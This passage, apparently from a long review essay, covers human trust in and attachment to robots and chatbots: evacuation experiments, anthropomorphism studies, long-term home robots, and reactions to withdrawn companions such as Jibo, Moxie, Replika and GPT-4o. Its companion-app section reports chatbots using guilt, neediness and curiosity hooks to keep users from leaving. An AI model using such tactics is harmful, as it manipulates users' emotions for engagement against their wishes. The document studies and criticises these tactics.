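The researchers also tried worse failures. With several volunteers, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner et al., 2018) reports that, of all 42 volunteers, 27 of the 29 who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who hadn't. These totals include standing by the robot in a smoky hallway, which is dangerous but not quite obedience.

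Wagner et al. doubt that trust explains the result. Many volunteers didn't notice the exit sign because they were looking at the robot, and some assumed the smoke was part of the experiment. When asked, 81% said following the robot meant they trusted it, but they may have inferred their trust from having just followed it. The volunteers may also have been trusting the researchers who supplied the robot. Every volunteer met a robot, so the experiment can't show whether they would have followed a lit arrow just as readily.

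Online versions of the task had different results. In a simulated maze described as an emergency, a single failure by the robot halved the share of people who chose to follow it again. When people played for a cash bonus instead, the share fell by 30%. Some of the bonus players said they no longer trusted the robot but kept using it because a bad guide seemed better than none. That choice is reasonable in a maze but not near a marked exit.

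The robot in the smoke was hardly human-like, apart from its pointing arms, and several volunteers said they had followed it because of its sign. A robot's explanations can also persuade people. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people in simulated evacuations were more likely to follow a robot away from the crowd if it gave a reason.

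### Odd requests and a locked door

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) tested obedience without an emergency. A home companion robot behaved either correctly or faultily, then asked participants to do unusual things, such as throw away private letters or pour orange juice into a flower pot. Participants thought the faulty robot was less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as likely to do what it asked. They were less willing to do something irreversible, and this made more difference than whether the robot was faulty.

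People seem to judge the request more than the robot making it. This is reassuring for drastic requests, but less reassuring for requests that look harmless but aren't.

Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, chose a request of that kind. They placed a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers follow them inside. A hidden operator drove the robot, which could film whatever it passed. In some trials it carried a box of cookies and the branding of Robot Grub, a fictional delivery company. The study involved 108 people in 72 trials:

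| The robot's request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave the building | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| To enter, with no disguise | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| To enter, with cookies | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

This experiment is better evidence about ordinary life than the staged fire, because nobody knew they were in an experiment until it was over. People who were alone were much more likely to help the robot when it carried cookies. Its body was the same either way, so its apparent purpose evidently reassured them. People who thought the robot was acting by itself were not significantly more or less likely to help than people who thought someone was controlling it.

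Booth and colleagues also conclude that people were as likely to let the robot in as out, but the samples are too small to support that. People who were alone let it out about twice as often as they let it in, and a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance with 26 people.

In 15 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. This may overstate how often people help despite suspecting a bomb, because the interviewers asked people who had helped what concerns they'd had, but asked people who had refused why they refused. The first question invites people to list every worry, so helpers may have been more likely to mention a bomb.

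After the encounter, people also rated their trust in autonomous systems. Those who reported more trust were more likely to have helped (a correlation of 0.38), but the ratings accounted for only about 15% of the variation in who helped. People make this kind of mistake with other people too. Booth and colleagues cite a report from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

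People don't automatically obey a human-like robot either. In the free-cookie experiment, *Too good to be true*, 21 people stole cookies from a Nao robot, and eight repeatedly pressed its power button. Nao told them not to touch it or take cookies without permission. Two quickly walked away, but most of the others were amused and touched it more, until the experimenters stepped in. Nobody stole from the human who offered cookies. People did comply with a robot's odd request in Bainbridge's experiment, but they were guests in a laboratory.

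### How much human likeness matters

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, pooled earlier studies and found that a robot's performance had the most influence on how much people trusted it. Across 11 experiments, the average effect of all the factors studied was 0.71 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who met the more favourable version of a robot would trust it more than a randomly chosen person who met the other version about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if the factor made no difference. Across ten other studies, the average correlation was 0.26, so a typical factor accounted for about 7% of the variation in trust between people.

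Those averages combine performance with much weaker influences. Performance alone can have a very large effect when the contrast is extreme. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, 32 people rated their trust in a robot at 6.0 on average after it had loosened rusty screws successfully every time, and at 2.7 after it had failed every time, a gap of more than two and a half standard deviations.

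Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) pooled 78 studies of human-like robot design, with about 6,000 participants, in *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction*. Overall, human-like features had a medium positive effect, conventionally about half a standard deviation. With an effect that size, a random person who met the more human-like robot would respond more favourably than a random person who met the less human-like one about 64% of the time. Most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot. The researchers found no positive effect on how well people performed tasks with it, how safe it seemed, or empathy.

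The lack of an effect on empathy is surprising, since Riek's participants felt sorrier for human-like robots. This suggests her result depends on the kind of robot and mistreatment people see. For trust, the two meta-analyses together suggest that a human-like design improves first impressions but matters less than whether the robot works.

Even first impressions of human-like machines vary. Booth and colleagues cite an experiment by Waytz, Heafner and Epley in which people expected a self-driving car to perform more competently the more human-like features it had. In *Human-robot interaction*, a study of robots' looks, 37 people said they would trust the first robot they saw a picture of. When the researchers introduced a robot with a face, 20 of the 37 became unsure or distrustful. But about 11 people, 52% of those who had been unsure about the first robot, said they would trust the one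 with a face. So more people may have lost trust than gained it. One participant thought human-like robots seemed more deceptive.

### When a human-like machine makes mistakes

In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) had 50 people talk and make joint decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted people or pushed illogical suggestions. It gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants, and stayed still with others. The researchers measured participants' brain activity (with a sensor on the forehead), their levels of the hormone oxytocin, how much they said they trusted Pepper, and how often its advice swayed them.

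Pepper's errors reduced people's trust in it and its influence on them, whether or not it was expressive. But when an expressive Pepper made errors, people's oxytocin rose, and those with higher levels trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. Ayaz and colleagues think the rise reflected suspicion, although oxytocin is best known for its role in social bonding.

They conclude that people become more suspicious of a robot that makes errors, especially if it is expressive. Trust and influence fell in both groups, so the evidence that expressiveness adds to suspicion comes from the hormone and brain measurements. That evidence is a correlation in a small sample. If half of the participants met the expressive robot, any correlation weaker than about 0.4 would not have been statistically significant, and studies that can detect only strong correlations tend to overstate the ones they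 find.

Still, suspicion is a plausible response to errors from something that seems to have a mind. People assume that a thermometer with a wrong reading is broken, but they may wonder whether an adviser who pushes a bad idea has a hidden motive. *Too good to be true* similarly concludes that people refused free gifts from robots because they inferred that the robot had bad intentions. Seeing agency in a machine gives people a reason to listen to its advice, but it also lets them suspect its motives.

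A friendly manner doesn't seem to protect a robot from this loss of trust. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* (2025) describes a study in which older adults liked a robot that seemed benevolent and touched them, but trusted it much less after it made an error with medication. Safety+Health's *'Three strikes'* reports an experiment in which 240 people each worked with a robot that made mistakes. After the third mistake, it could not win back their trust by apologising, explaining, denying the mistake or promising to do better.

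Human likeness could therefore raise trust at first and make it drop more after an error, without leaving it lower than trust in a plain robot. Suppose people start out trusting a plain robot at 5 out of 7 and a human-like one at 6, and an error brings both down to 3. Trust in the human-like robot has fallen further, but people are no less likely to listen to it than to the plain one. To show that human likeness does lasting damage, researchers would have to find that trust in the human-like robot ends up lower. The Pepper experiment provides tentative evidence of this for some people but doesn't establish it.

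### Companion apps that don't want to say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and some earn more the longer users stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. They had the language model GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps, exchange four messages with the chatbot, and then say it was leaving.

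On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies to goodbyes (37.4%) used emotional tactics to discourage the user from leaving. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, used no such tactics in its replies to 200 goodbyes, so a companion chatbot can evidently operate without them.

In three sets of conversations with other chatbots and with Flourish, people said goodbye only 12% to 23% of the time. If people said goodbye as often on the five apps, roughly 4% to 9% of conversations there would include one of these replies. Heavy users would see more of them, because people were more likely to say goodbye in long conversations.

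To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a kind farewell or one of five lines based on the apps. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app:

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
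|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to say first | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says they aren't going | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

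De Freitas and colleagues summarise the effect as up to 14 times more engagement. That figure reflects an increase from 0.23 messages to 3.60, so the most effective line kept people for about 80 more seconds and three more short messages. In another experiment, the effect was much the same whether people had chatted for 5 minutes or 15.

Curiosity and anger seemed to keep people talking, while guilt and enjoyment did not. Angry people wrote more but didn't stay longer, perhaps because they were telling the chatbot off. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Among people who kept writing after Jessie grabbed their arm, 33% reacted negatively, compared with 4% of those it tempted with one more thing to say. But participants rated their feelings after they finished, so some may have inferred from staying that they had been curious.

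The needy and forceful lines made people much more inclined to quit, but the curiosity hook did not, so a company could use the hook to keep users with little risk of driving them away. Yet only 16% of the manipulative replies on the apps used it, while 55% hinted that the user was leaving too soon or hurting the chatbot, the two approaches that kept people for the least time. This suggests that nobody had carefully tuned the replies to keep people talking. The language models may simply have been imitating clingy characters.

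### Is a goodbye like a plea?

Jessie's "Please don't leave, I need you!" is the line most like Nao's plea not to be switched off. It added the least time of these lines, and people who received it seem to have lost interest in what Jessie would say next. But most people who left Nao on said they pitied it or respected its wishes.

Nao's plea and Jessie's probably work mainly in different ways. Nao asked not to be switched off, and granting that took no effort. Jessie asked for more of the user's time, though it would still be available the next day. People also expect a companion app to seek their attention, so they may see a needy line as a sales tactic. However, the experiments are hard to compare because they measured different feelings. De Freitas and colleagues asked about guilt over leaving, which is not the same as pity, while Horstmann's participants explained their behavior in their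 own words. Nao was also physically in the room. A fairer comparison would have a robot and a chatbot each ask to be left on and ask to keep talking.

Politeness may be common to both. Of 250 people who kept writing to the chatbot Jessie, 43% replied courteously, and 75% repeated that they were leaving. One reassured it, "You have been more than enough". The media equation predicts this kind of courtesy. The extra messages give a chatbot more chances to persuade people to stay.

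### Too much reliance and too little

People who see a mind in a machine can rely on it too much, because they credit it with knowledge and good intentions it doesn't have. But the most striking cases of overtrust involved two robots that weren't human-like, one with a sign and one carrying cookies, so rules aimed only at human-like machines would miss them. Regulators should also look at what a machine claims to be, such as an emergency guide or a medical adviser, and whether that claim is justified.

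Warning people in advance may not be enough. In the fire experiment, an experimenter told some volunteers that the robot had broken down, yet nearly everyone who had seen it fail still followed it or stayed beside it. According to Georgia Tech, volunteers questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. When a machine's advice is uncertain, the machine should therefore indicate this at the moment someone is about to act on it. Safety tests should also record whether people follow bad advice, since questionnaires would have missed much of the problem in Salem's experiment.

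Trusting a robot too little can do as much harm as trusting it too much. Suppose a robot gives out the right pills 99 times in 100, and a forgetful patient gets them right 95 times in 100. A patient who stops using the robot after one error will then get the wrong pills five times as often. If a human-like manner makes people see errors as a sign of bad faith, more of them could give up on the robot. Publishing a machine's error rate next to that of the person it would replace would at least help people decide whether to keep using it.

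Complaints and lost customers give companion app companies a reason to remove the neediest lines, but not the curiosity hook. Laws on companion chatbots that ban only guilt and threats would still allow the curiosity hook, which is the most effective line. A simpler rule would ban any attempt to keep users talking after they say goodbye, whatever emotion it appeals to.

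## Whether these reactions last and replicate

In most of the experiments on sympathy, shutdown and trust, people had known the robot for less than an hour. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, cite a review of 30 studies of people's attachment to robots, of which 16 ended within a day and only five lasted at least two months. An owner may live with a machine for years, so a student's reaction to an unfamiliar Nao robot predicts what owners will do only if the reaction lasts once people are used to the robot.

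### The novelty effect

People often show more interest in a technology, and rate it more highly, simply because it is new to them, which is called the novelty effect. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, gives two examples. Children at first learned more from robot tutors than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. In another study, people who talked to a chatbot over three weeks found it less likeable, believable and intimate with each conversation.

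Novelty may also affect whether people think a machine has a mind. *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction*, a study of students living with a robot pet, suggests that new experiences with a robot can contribute to anthropomorphism. Kühne and colleagues found in a panel study of 8- and 9-year-olds that anthropomorphism was highest at the first meeting and then generally declined, though some children continued to see the robot as fairly human-like.

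Few studies run long enough to show whether these reactions last. *Long-term interactions with social robots* (Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 120 "long-term" studies, but a study needed only more than three sessions across three consecutive days to qualify. The neuroscientist Emily Cross told Robohub that studies rarely exceed ten hours of contact, after which participants tend to get bored. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* ran ten sessions over five weeks and still couldn't rule out that its participants were in a "honeymoon period".

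Cross, Riddoch and colleagues (2019), in *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socializing with a robot*, tested whether living with a robot changes empathy for it by scanning 26 people's brains before and after each spent a week with a small Cozmo robot at home. They expected the week to make people's responses to a robot in pain more like their responses to a human in pain, but found no such change. A week is short, though, and 26 people are too few to rule out a small effect.

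### Living with a robot for months

*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2016) studied 70 robots placed in people's homes for up to six months. People's opinions of the robot fell at first and later rose. The researchers attribute the rise to the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar.

Another possible explanation is that the people who disliked the robot had dropped out. The same team repeatedly interviewed 21 people who had Karotz, a rabbit-shaped robot that read out news, weather and reminders. According to *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (2018), 18 were still giving interviews after two weeks, 13 after two months and 7 after six months. If the 14 who dropped out had rated the robot 3 out of 7 at the start and the seven who stayed had rated it 6,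 the average would have risen from 4 to 6 without anyone changing their mind.

The growth in attachment is harder to explain by people dropping out. Comments about being emotionally attached to Karotz rose from about 2% of the experiences coded at two months (roughly 7 comments) to 8% at six months (roughly 16), even though the number of people had almost halved. One woman said, "I would regret it if I did not have him anymore." However, the interviewers asked different questions at each stage, which may have prompted more of these comments at six months. Comments about the robot's personality never exceeded 3%, which suggests that people can become attached to a machine without often talking about it as a character.

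Others got bored. One student, who had tried most of Karotz's programs by six months, compared the robot to a toy. In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), de Graaf and colleagues conclude that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over, and useful for them to keep using it. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) similarly found that families generally used a robot less as the novelty wore off, but that use of its main activities fell less than use of its jokes and dances.

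Older people's use of robots can also settle at a lower level. In *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline*, participants talked to the robot less towards the end of the trial than in the first week, but didn't stop. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* followed five women aged 85 to 90, four of whom wanted to keep using the robot after 18 months. They valued its greetings and reports of the date and weather, even though its replies were often slow, repetitive or off-topic.

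*Living with a robot at home* quotes a Canadian care resident who said, "I have a friend and he left," after researchers took away a robot that residents had used for video visits. The same resident also said they had liked seeing people through the robot, so they may have missed the visits as much as the machine. Another resident didn't mind losing the robot because he could still phone his family.

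In the longest follow-up, *The robot that stayed* (2025), Zhao and McEwen returned to 19 families in the Toronto area four years after the families had started using Luka, a robot that reads picture books aloud. The children, now 7 to 10, no longer needed it, and most families used it far less. But 18 of the 19 had kept it, and 12 described it with affection or concern for its wellbeing. One boy had cried "He's dead! We killed him!" when the battery ran out.

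Ten of the children speculated that Luka had feelings or got lonely, though usually with a sheepish laugh. One parent said the family was reluctant to throw it out because that would feel like discarding a gift, not because they thought it was alive. All the families had chosen to buy a Luka, so they were probably keener on robots than most. Zhao and McEwen didn't ask how many had kept a favourite teddy bear, which would have shown whether the robot was special.

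Still, how much people use a robot appears to be a poor guide to whether they would give it up. Judging by Luka's owners, a company could get more than a few complaints if it withdrew a robot, even if its logs show that owners hardly switch it on.

Three researchers at the University of Potsdam recently argued that people's acceptance of a robot depends on how they experience it over repeated encounters, including its voice, touch and movement, as well as on what it can do. Their work is a theoretical analysis with no new experiment, although news coverage in November 2026, including idw's *Beginn einer wundervollen Freundschaft?* (2026), presented it as a finding. The argument is compatible with the home studies, though de Graaf's participants put more weight on usefulness than it might suggest.

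### A classic experiment, 28 years later

If reactions fade as one person gets used to one robot, they might also fade as a society gets used to a technology. Heyselaar tested this by repeating a 1994 experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues that helped establish the media equation.

The experiment relied on the fact that people give kinder feedback to someone's face than to a third party. A computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave them a test and then praised its own teaching. Participants rated the computer's performance either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. The computer had no face, voice or name and never called itself "I".

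| | 1994 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in these two groups | About 20 Stanford undergraduates | 132 people, average age 23, mostly women |
| Average rating given on the same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating given on a different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |

In 1994, people were about 1.6 standard deviations more positive about the computer when they gave their evaluations to that computer directly. In 2022 there was no difference. The new experiment had 132 participants and would probably have detected a difference of half a standard deviation, so a politeness effect close to the original size is very unlikely.

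Heyselaar suggests that people treat a machine socially only while the technology is emerging. In the early 1990s, even regular computer users mostly wrote documents and emails, so a computer that taught and praised was new to them. If Heyselaar is right, people could stop treating today's robots and chatbots socially within a generation.

That would be a big change, and one failed replication isn't enough to establish it. The original effect may have been smaller than reported. With ten people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so any significant effect in a study that small will look large. The new participants were also at a Dutch university, not Stanford. And, as Heyselaar acknowledges, they may have assumed that the two computers were connected and been polite on both. The ratings fit that explanation, since both 2022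 groups were about as positive as the polite group in 1994.

Heyselaar also points to earlier studies that found social responses to new technologies, such as a car's voice navigation in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but not to more familiar ones. The pattern isn't convincing, because the "familiar" examples include a text chatbot in 2003, when few people had used one, and robots in 2021, only five years after the lost robot. A better test would give the same task to people with different amounts of experience of the same machine.

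### Machines that keep changing

The desktop computer in Heyselaar's experiment behaved just as the one in 1994 had, but a company can give a chatbot or robot a new voice, a better memory or a different personality overnight. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will keep treating chatbots socially, because chatbots are still emerging and give richer social cues than a desktop computer could.

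Those two reasons lead to different predictions. If people react because the machine is new, their reactions should fade between updates and recover after each one. If they react to its cues, a machine that converses well could keep its effect for as long as people use it. The survey in which frequent ChatGPT users were more likely to think it conscious fits the second prediction better, though thinking it conscious could also lead people to use it more.

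The home studies can't settle whether these reactions last, because most of the robots had a small repertoire. Karotz's owners, for example, could hear its full repertoire within a few weeks. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) points out that much of the research on robots in public places was done before robots used large language models to converse, and that few studies follow the same people across repeated encounters.

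People might also develop habits specific to machines. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes the idea that, with experience, people stop applying the social rules they use with each other to media and adopt separate ones. Someone might thank a chatbot but feel fine abandoning it mid-sentence. There is some evidence that people already treat robots and people differently. In *One size fits all?*, researchers adapted a test of considerateness between humans for use with robots, and participants treated the robots less considerately than they would have treated people.

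### Small samples and students

Heyselaar calculated that an experiment comparing two groups needs about 64 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect (half a standard deviation). The chance is about 35% with 21 people per group, roughly the size of each of Horstmann's four groups, and about 18% with ten. Replications this small are therefore weak evidence when they fail, and also when they succeed if researchers publish only their significant results.

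Studies of bodily responses are often even smaller. Suzuki and colleagues' experiment on robot hands had 15 participants. *Empathic embarrassment towards non-human agents in virtual environments* started with 24 but had to discard data from seven. Participants' skin conductance was somewhat higher in response to an embarrassed human character than to an embarrassed robot, but the difference was not significant, and the researchers suspect they had too few participants.

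Direct replications of the best-known robot experiments are scarce. Őrsi's study of a Nao that expressed a fear of the dark is close to a replication of Horstmann's, but it had no silent robot for comparison and gave participants a firm instruction instead of a choice. Hardware also makes replication difficult. *Introducing M* (2026), which presents a new robot that other laboratories can modify, notes that researchers depend on a few platforms that are either commercially fragile, such as Nao and Jibo, or used only in the laboratory that built them.

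Many participants are also students, who are used to following researchers' instructions. Few of them have lived with a robot or depend on one. Matheus and colleagues found that long-term studies do better, covering a wide range of ages, although few included teenagers or took place in workplaces. Results from students are probably a reasonable guide to how a young adult will react to a delivery robot on the pavement, but a poor guide to how an 85-year-old widow will react to losing her companion robot.

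### Is Japan more accepting of robots?

The funerals that owners in Japan held for AIBO, Sony's robot dog, show attachment to robots, but they don't show that it is more common there than elsewhere. People often cite them as evidence that Japan is unusually fond of robots. One Luka family of Japanese heritage also connected keeping the robot with customs of respect for objects, but 17 other families in the Toronto area kept theirs too. Reactions within Japan also vary, since children there kicked Robovie in shopping centres.

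Surveys provide a more direct comparison. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots*, gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. The Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. The results are almost 20 years old, and they don't represent whole countries because about half of the participants came from online AIBO communities. The survey is still a good reason not to assume that Japanese voters would be the first to demand protection for robots.

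### What counts as a bond

In everyday language, someone is attached to a machine if they have a lasting bond with it and would be distressed to lose it. Khan and Blagrove set a higher standard, borrowed from research on infants, couples and animals. They ask four questions about a person and a particular robot. Zhao and McEwen's study of Luka shows how the procedure works:

| Question | What would count as a yes | Luka |
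|---|---|---|
| Is there a tie? | It outlasts the novelty, matters to the person, leads them to seek contact, and causes distress when something interrupts it | Mostly yes, but nobody took the robot away to test for distress |
| Is it selective? | The person prefers this robot to an identical one with which they have no history | Not tested |
| Does the robot regulate the person's body? | For example, its presence reduces their stress response | Not tested |
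| Does it provide security? | The person seeks it out when frightened, and explores more confidently when it is available | Not tested, though one girl afraid of the dark took it to her room |

A tie counts as an attachment if the answers to the first, second and fourth questions are yes, and as an "affective social bond" if the answers to the first three are yes. Khan and Blagrove classify the families' relationship with Luka as an "affectional tie", which requires a yes only to the first question.

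Even that is generous, because they say that a tie must show all four signs in the first row but accept Luka without a test of separation. They are stricter with a five-month study of a robot in a toddlers' classroom, classifying it as showing no relationship partly because nobody tested for distress there either.

None of the 16 entries in Khan and Blagrove's sample of published work qualifies as an attachment or an affective social bond. Seven show no relationship to classify, five show an affectional tie, and three show a bodily effect that might not depend on the particular robot. The last shows a preference for a particular machine, among AIBO owners who paid to have their robots repaired. The sample isn't systematic, but Khan and Blagrove also say that no study anywhere has established both selectivity and regulation.

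This doesn't show that people can't bond with robots, because in nearly every case the researchers hadn't run the necessary tests, such as measuring stress hormones. People can also have political influence without meeting the definition, for example when an owner writes to a newspaper or joins a protest.

For a company planning to withdraw a robot, the most important question is probably whether owners' attachment is selective. Owners who simply like a certain kind of robot should accept a new one, but those attached to a particular robot may not. Researchers can test this more easily with robots than with animals because they can copy one robot's memories into an identical body. If owners accept the copy, the company could avoid much of their distress by preserving the data, but a free replacement won't satisfy owners who insist on the original.

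## What happened when companies withdrew machines people were attached to

Companies withdraw machines for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of money or a newer model. Each withdrawal is a rough field test of the laboratory findings, because owners have had months or years to become attached and the loss is real. The test is rough because researchers mostly hear from people who post about their loss, not from those who just buy something else. Owners also can't stop a company from closing its servers, whereas a participant in an experiment who pities a robot can leave it on.

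### Robots that lost their repairs or their servers

Sony stopped repairing its AIBO robot dogs in 2014, and owners held funerals for them (inbetweenminds, *Abrupt Termination*). *Death of a Robot* (Carter, Reig and colleagues, 2020) describes a Japanese repair business that offered Buddhist rites for dogs it couldn't fix, whose parts could then go into other dogs. The funerals had a practical use as well as an emotional one, so they are weaker evidence of grief than they might seem.

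Repairers could help AIBO because the robot dog didn't depend on Sony's servers, but Jibo, a talking home robot that cost about $900, relied on its maker's servers. When the business collapsed in 2019, Jibo told its owners that "our interactions with each other are going to be limited", according to WorkingNation.

The company that made Jibo was closing, so owners had nobody to bargain with. Inquirer's *Be wary of robot emotions; 'simulated love is never love'* describes a couple who had been talking about moving Jibo into an empty guest bedroom. When they heard the news, the wife compared Jibo to an annoying dog and said, "you realize you actually loved it all along". In Zeus News' *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart*, an owner who worked from home describes watching Jibo die "skill by skill".

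Carter and colleagues studied how people wrote about such endings on Twitter. They collected tweets from the week after ten announcements, which concerned three celebrities, three famous animals, three robots and the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral. The robots were Jibo, another home robot named Kuri, and NASA's Mars rover Opportunity. The researchers removed identifying details from up to 100 tweets about each subject and asked 354 people to guess what the tweets were about. They also searched a larger set of tweets for "R.I.P." and similar phrases:

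| Subject | Guesses that the tweet was about a human | Tweets with "R.I.P." | Tweets in the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three celebrities | 92–96% | 51–72% | About 4,900 each |
| Three animals | 76–85% | 52–56% | 425 to 4,910 |
| Opportunity | 63% | 9% | 4,824 |
| Jibo | 45% | 5% | 192 |
| Kuri | 38% | 4% | 86 |
| Notre-Dame | 54% | 0.4% | 4,942 |

Carter and colleagues conclude that people mourn robots in much the same words they use for living things, but reserve some language for people. Participants' guesses about what each tweet mourned are weak support for this, because they took tweets about a burning cathedral to be about a human more often than they did tweets about the robots Jibo or Kuri. Many probably assumed that any sad message was about a person. The use of "R.I.P." is a better test, and on that measure robots are far closer to the cathedral than to the animals.

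People used more human-like language about Opportunity than about either home robot, although the rover had no social abilities and was on another planet. Fame may matter more than companionship for public mourning. In one week, people posted fewer than 200 original tweets about Jibo's end under the hashtags and account name the researchers searched, perhaps because so few people owned a Jibo.

Moxie was a foot-tall blue robot that Embodied made as a companion for children aged five to ten. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round collapsed. Videos spread of children sobbing and pleading to save their friend. Embodied sent parents a letter to help them explain the closure. It also released OpenMoxie, software that lets a family run the robot's basic functions without the company's servers.

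Researchers disagree about how good this response was. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 cases in which a company changed or closed an AI companion, and counts Moxie among the few with both adequate notice and practical help. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) calls OpenMoxie damage control, because the notice came at the last minute and installing the software took technical skill. *Disrupted Companionship* scores help only as present or absent, so its scores can't distinguish a tool that any parent can use from one that needs a programmer.

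Yang and colleagues also deliberately chose clips of children upset about losing Moxie, showed them to 72 American adults in a four-minute video, and asked whether the service should have to continue. Even after the video, supporters and opponents were nearly equal in number, and a substantial share were unsure. Supporters suggested a final software update that would let the robot work offline, a subscription of $10 a month, or government money. Opponents asked who would pay for a bankrupt company's servers, or thought the attachment was unhealthy. Some thought the loss could teach children to cope with grief.

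### Companion apps that changed or closed

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere without warning. Chatbots that had flirted with their users began to say, "let's change the subject". Seven weeks after the order, the company let people who had signed up before February restore their old companions, including erotic role-play.

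*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the order to 141 a day after it. Part of that increase came from people posting more in general, since positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60 a day, but the negative share of all posts still grew from about 25% to 38%. No similar rise occurred in February 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal almost certainly caused it.

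Replika's users saw a familiar personality change overnight. The app still worked, but many felt that they had lost someone. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that they described their companions as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". Hromatko's participants, by contrast, only imagined erasing a robot's memories.

De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users how they would feel if various things they used or loved no longer existed. On a 100-point scale, users expected to mourn Replika (64) less than a pet (75) but more than a favourite brand (47). Yet they expected to be no more disappointed about losing Replika than about losing their favourite app. This suggests that the mourning they expected was different from annoyance at losing a product. The users came from Replika's official forums, though, so they were probably among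 its most enthusiastic users.

Soulmate, another companion app, shut down in September 2023 with about a week's notice. Jaime Banks (2024) collected written accounts from about 60 users around the time of the closure. Many described the loss as a death, literally or metaphorically, while a few were merely disappointed. The users knew they had been talking to software. In Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, Banks said that users would say, "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are".

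Many of Banks's respondents tried to rebuild their companions on other apps. They might have accepted a good enough copy, but Soulmate gave them no help to make one. Of the 30 cases that Do and colleagues compared, 20 lacked adequate notice and 22 lacked practical help, such as an export tool or a refund.

Do and colleagues also analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from communities affected by 19 of these cases. Language that their software classed as anxious, stressed or suicidal became more common as soon as the change took effect. Several of the measures increased more when users had lost a way of relating to the companion or had received no help.

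These results probably overstate the effect of a typical update. The researchers included a change only if users had visibly reacted badly to it, except where users lost access completely. The software also classifies posts by their wording, so it might misclassify a complaint that a company had "killed" a chatbot as a sign of suicidal thinking.

In 15 of the 30 cases, companies acted because of safety or legal requirements. Character.AI, a service on which people chat with fictional characters, barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025, and several users called the loss "absolute hell". In China, rules against services that induce emotional dependence took effect on 15 July 2026. Sixth Tone reports that Alibaba shut Qwen's companion features the same day, while ByteDance gave Doubao users three months to move their characters to another app. A rule that protects future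 users from attachment can therefore hurt people who are already attached, unless it gives them time to adjust.

### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to it. During the launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying customers.

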